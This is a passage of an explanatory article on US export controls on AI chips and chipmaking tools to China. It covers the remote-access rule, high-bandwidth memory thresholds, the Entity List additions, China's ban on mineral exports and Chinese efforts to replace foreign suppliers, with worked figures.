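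If the TPP of each chip simply adds up, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2.7 times as much computing power, so a Chinese company could no longer rent an equivalent cluster from one of these data centers without a license, though it could still rent a few hundred H100s. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, even though these can use a lot of computing power.

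Because a buyer could change customers after export, the license requirement also applies when someone who already has the chips transfers them or starts using them to provide access above the limit. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and many comments are likely to address the limit and the method for adding up data centers.

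### The argument over selling weaker chips

Nvidia argues against the bans on the grounds that Chinese companies will build AI anyway, and that without American chips they will use Huawei's. Huawei would then earn money to improve its products, and developers would write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

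Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the restrictions cut the company's share of China's AI datacenter chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips had taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived.

But by 2026 the United States could not restore Nvidia's position in China just by issuing licenses. It allowed the H20 again in July 2025 and opened the way for the H200 in January 2026, and both times the Chinese government held its own companies back from buying the chips. Nvidia could argue that China had learned from the bans not to rely on American suppliers. That is probably partly true, although China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022.

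The case for restricting even weaker chips depends on Chinese companies being short of computing power. If they could get all they wanted from Huawei, an extra Nvidia chip would mostly replace a Chinese one instead of adding to what they can do. The 879,868 approved chips would have provided at least as much computing power as 5.9 million H20s, about four times as many as Nvidia had probably sold in China.

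Evidence from 2026 points strongly to a shortage. By the end of October, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The import limits could partly explain the increase, but Chinese chips were evidently not filling the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, but even several times that number would be well below the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell.

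The Chinese government's policy also weakens Nvidia's case. Officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference, the work of running trained models. Under that policy, companies use American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, and Huawei keeps a protected market in which to improve. The sales would add to China's computing power without doing much to hold Huawei back.

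Demand for a still weaker chip is further evidence of the shortage. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for workstations, and the 2023 rules treat workstation cards more leniently than datacenter chips. But the buyers run some of China's largest datacenters and want the cards mainly for inference (Stan, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026). A year earlier, Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they were hoping for something better.

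Nvidia's limited production may restrict China's supply of these cards more than the export rules do. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million, but Nvidia may be able to make no more than three million for all its customers in 2027. One person told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested.

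## The December 2024 package: memory, equipment and the Entity List

On December 2, 2024, seven weeks before the Biden administration left office, BIS released two more rules. One restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. The other added 140 entries to the Entity List and modified 14. These rules mostly targeted China's efforts to make its own chips, whereas the earlier updates had dealt mainly with chips it could buy.

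### Why BIS turned to memory

A fast processor is of little use if its memory can't keep up, so almost all datacenter AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. By 2024 Huawei could design AI processors and SMIC, China's largest foundry, could make them, but the HBM came from abroad. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of the world's supply. The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), says that China's own AI chips "rely upon imported HBM". Restricting HBM was therefore a way to limit China's output of these chips, which the United States neither made nor sold.

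The rule defines restricted memory by its density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimeters

Memory needs a license if the result is above 2. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, supplies 819 gigabytes per second and measures about 11 millimeters on each side, or 121 square millimeters. Its density is

819 ÷ 121 ≈ 6.8

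or more than three times the threshold. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was above the line. Ordinary memory is far below it, as these approximate figures for typical products show.

| Memory | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Area (square millimeters) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, used in gaming cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
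| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |

A limit on bandwidth alone would have encouraged designers to use more, smaller memory stacks. BIS therefore divided bandwidth by area, as it had divided processor performance by area in 2023 to solve the same problem.

The license requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and shipments elsewhere if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of them. BIS presumes denial for those companies and approval for anyone else. It also applied its 2022 foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to HBM. Otherwise the control would have missed most of the supply, because Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean.

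### The exemptions

Some American and allied companies have their chips packaged in China. To let them continue, BIS created a license exception for memory with a density below 3.3. Of the types in the table, only HBM2 qualifies. The chip's designer has to buy the memory directly, and the seller has to ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't use the exception, and the finished chip must generally stay below the thresholds for restricted processors.

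The conditions depend on who owns the packaging site. A site owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks. If more than 1 percent of the stacks are missing and the exporter can't find out why, the exporter must report this to BIS within 60 days.

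A much larger exemption covers HBM already packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the 2023 chip thresholds were enough to control the finished product. But those thresholds don't measure memory, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which had more memory than the H100. Smugglers have also exploited the exemption to bring HBM into China, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026), a summary of an investigation by The Information.

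BIS also added HBM to a temporary general license, which lets companies from the United States and friendly countries use Chinese manufacturers to make products for use outside China. If the memory goes into consumer electronics, the product can be used in China too. The same license allows toolmakers to keep buying less sensitive parts from China, and BIS extended that permission from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

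The whole license expires on December 31, 2026, and BIS does not appear to have extended it as of early December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centers, did not amend the part of the regulations that contains the license. If the license lapses, companies that send newer HBM to China for packaging will need individual licenses.

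### Tools for making memory and processors

The package restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for etching, thin-film deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning. It also restricted three types of software, one of which allows less advanced machines to produce advanced chips.

Several of the new controls would make it harder for China to produce its own HBM. A stack needs thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through each memory die. To make them, a manufacturer first etches deep, narrow holes in the silicon. The rule restricts machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometers per minute and with less than 2 percent variation. BIS chose the depth ratio to exclude older processes, and the speed and uniformity figures to describe machines good enough for mass production.

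It also changed the definition of an advanced memory chip, which determines whether a factory counts as advanced. The old definition used the spacing of features on the chip, with a limit of 18 nanometers. Manufacturers could keep that spacing and still fit in more memory, either with a more compact layout or by stacking. The new definition covers DRAM, the ordinary working memory that HBM stacks are made of, if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Because the rule divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint, a 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack comes to

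128 gigabits ÷ 121 ≈ 1.1

which is nearly four times the limit. Six weeks later BIS tightened the definition again. It lowered the density limit to 0.20 and added a separate test based on the number of vias in each die.

### A foreign machine with one chip inside

American companies make only some of the world's chipmaking equipment, and BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying machines from other countries. It wrote two new foreign direct product rules to restrict those sales. The first covers the most sensitive machines going to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The second covers a wider range of equipment, but only if a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved in the deal or will use the equipment in its own products.

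Both rules cover foreign machines that contain even one chip made with US tools. BIS concluded from supply chain data that American equipment is so common in chip factories that any chip was probably made with some of it. A chip in a listed machine is therefore a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. If the chip is American, the US rules apply whatever its share of the machine's value. Normally, a foreign product going to China comes under US jurisdiction only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value.

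Suppose a Singaporean company builds an etching machine in Singapore. The machine contains one controller chip, which a Taiwanese factory made with American equipment. Whether the company needs a US license under the two rules depends on the machine and the buyer.

| Machine | Buyer | License under the new product rules |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most sensitive types | Any chip factory in China | Yes, because of the destination |
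| A less sensitive type on the control list | A Chinese company without the Footnote 5 mark | No |
| A less sensitive type on the control list | A Footnote 5 company | Yes, because of the customer |

A Japanese company shipping the same machines from Japan would not need a US license under either rule. BIS exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, because, it explained, their governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to restrict the equipment themselves. Japan and the Netherlands matter most because they are home to Tokyo Electron and ASML, two of the largest toolmakers. A Chinese-owned company in Japan does not get the exemption.

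South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement too, so membership of such groups can't fully explain the list. The destination rule also exempts exporters in any country that adopts equivalent controls, which gives the governments left out a reason to adopt them.

Commenters had complained in 2023 that China would buy from foreign competitors instead. BIS made a small concession by generally reviewing license applications under the Footnote 5 rule case by case if a foreign machine that needs no license can do the same job.

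### The Entity List additions

The official summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) places the 140 new entries under China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All 14 modified entries were Chinese. Reuters counted more than 100 toolmakers, nearly two dozen chip companies and two investment companies among the Chinese additions. The toolmakers included Piotech, SiCarrier and Naura, China's largest. The chip companies included Swaysure and Pensun, which US lawmakers had linked to Huawei.

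BIS gave the Footnote 5 mark to the sixteen companies it considered most important to advanced chipmaking in China. It also tightened its policy on SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since 2020. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), BIS now presumes it will deny licenses for everything subject to US rules that SMIC wants to buy, except equipment for factories that use 200-millimeter wafers, smaller silicon discs used mostly for older types of chip. Three companies in China also lost a general permission to receive certain goods without individual licenses.

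The most surprising omission from the Entity List was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM and the Chinese company best placed to produce HBM. Its suppliers still had to follow the controls on sensitive machines and on factories making advanced memory. But CXMT could buy many other goods that a listed company could not, which is hard to reconcile with the attention to HBM in the rest of the package.

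### The aim of slowing China's chip industry

In 2022 and 2023, officials had mainly discussed what China's military could do with advanced chips. They kept to that argument in 2024 but were more open about wanting to hold back Chinese chip production. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the two main objectives were to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem".

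Raimondo said the package would "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies" that threaten US security. Sullivan spoke more generally of working with allies to protect American technology "proactively and aggressively". The press release repeated his "small yard, high fence" slogan, although the package added well over a hundred companies to the Entity List.

BIS connected the industrial aim to the military one by pointing to Chinese policy. China wants a world-class military by 2049, and its state media have called chips the "main battlefield" of the program to merge civilian and military industry. If the government intends its chip industry to serve the military, weakening the industry weakens the military. The argument is reasonable for the most advanced chips. But the same factories and toolmakers serve civilian customers, and holding back an entire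 supply chain is hard to distinguish from economic competition.

### Stockpiles and unlisted subsidiaries

Critics said the rules had taken too long. The administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands for months, and the press was reporting on the planned restrictions by the summer of 2024, so Chinese companies had time to buy equipment and memory in advance. After the announcement, companies still had until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls. BIS had defended the immediate start of the 2022 rule by saying that a delay would allow stockpiling.

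The purchases were large. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, put 2024 equipment sales in China at $49.6 billion, 35 percent more than the year before, though some of the buying was for ordinary expansion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. Kessler, the head of BIS, said Huawei could make at most 200,000 processors in 2025. At that rate, the stacks would last about eight years. Still, without the negotiations, Japanese and Dutch companies might have taken the sales that American toolmakers lost.

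Critics also objected that BIS listed individual companies and factories, which leaves a listed company's other subsidiaries free to buy. BIS knew about this problem, and in its new guidance it warns sellers to be suspicious of a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company or orders something designed for one. If a factory making older chips is physically connected to an advanced one, the seller must treat the two as a single factory unless it can show otherwise. These warnings help, but they depend on sellers noticing the signs.

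In September 2025 BIS adopted a more general rule that extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule in November 2025, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027, so the restrictions still don't automatically cover these companies.

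The 2024 controls have mostly survived the change of administration. The Trump administration tightened them for some foreign-owned factories in China by ending Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing permission to import American tools. It then granted the two companies a license for 2026 only, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. For finished chips, the policy has loosened. The government now allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China, and each one carries six stacks of HBM3E, a newer type of memory than HBM3. Huawei would need a license to buy HBM3E separately and almost certainly wouldn't get one.

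### China's ban on mineral exports

China retaliated the day after the announcement by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with military uses, and by ordering stricter checks on graphite. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fiber, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, so American buyers could not easily replace it.

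The Chinese government suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Exporters still need Chinese licenses, and a separate ban on sales to the US military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Chinese suspension now ends 17 days after the US suspension of its rule on subsidiaries. Both governments seem to be keeping these measures available for negotiations by extending the truce a couple of months at a time.

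### Is memory holding Huawei back?

In 2026, Huawei told some customers that its next top AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. It also asked some customers to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Stan notes that The Information's account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

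Part of the price increase probably comes from a worldwide shortage of memory. But Huawei would not ask its customers to look for HBM if it had plenty. Either Huawei has made far more chips than Kessler expected, or the stockpile was smaller than SemiAnalysis thought, or its older memory is unsuitable for the new chips. The Chinese government has also treated the control as a serious problem. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease the HBM restrictions as part of a trade deal.

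According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and Huawei sells chips with HBM that it calls its own but has not named the manufacturer. CXMT has started limited production of HBM3E and in October sent samples to Alibaba's chip unit and to Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of stacks that work, at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to start about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones.

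Yields can improve quickly, however, because small errors multiply in a stack. Suppose a stack has 12 layers and one bad layer ruins it. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of being good, the share of working stacks is

0.90¹² ≈ 28 percent

At 97 percent per layer, it is

0.97¹² ≈ 69 percent

On these assumptions, CXMT would match SK Hynix's yield if it raised the yield of each layer by seven percentage points. It would still be well behind, since SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3E in March 2024. The equipment controls seem to be part of the reason for CXMT's lag. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that CXMT is also turning to custom three-dimensional DRAM because it can't get the tools for HBM.

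### Are the controls speeding up substitution?

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls help Chinese suppliers grow. The AI chip market fits this argument. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are gaining share as Nvidia retreats, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese products to take nearly all of the market. But market share is a poor measure of progress when both governments are limiting imports, because a company can supply 90 percent of the market while buyers get far fewer chips than they want.

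The critics have a stronger case on equipment. Naura's revenue rose by about 30 percent in the first half of 2025, to 16 billion yuan, even though it was now on the Entity List. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. That rule would have been much less practical if Chinese chipmakers had been free to buy the best foreign machines. But the government had been funding Chinese toolmakers for years before the controls.

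Lithography remains the hardest part to replace. Reuters also reported that month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, the type that prints the finest features and that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The government was targeting 2028 for that, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.
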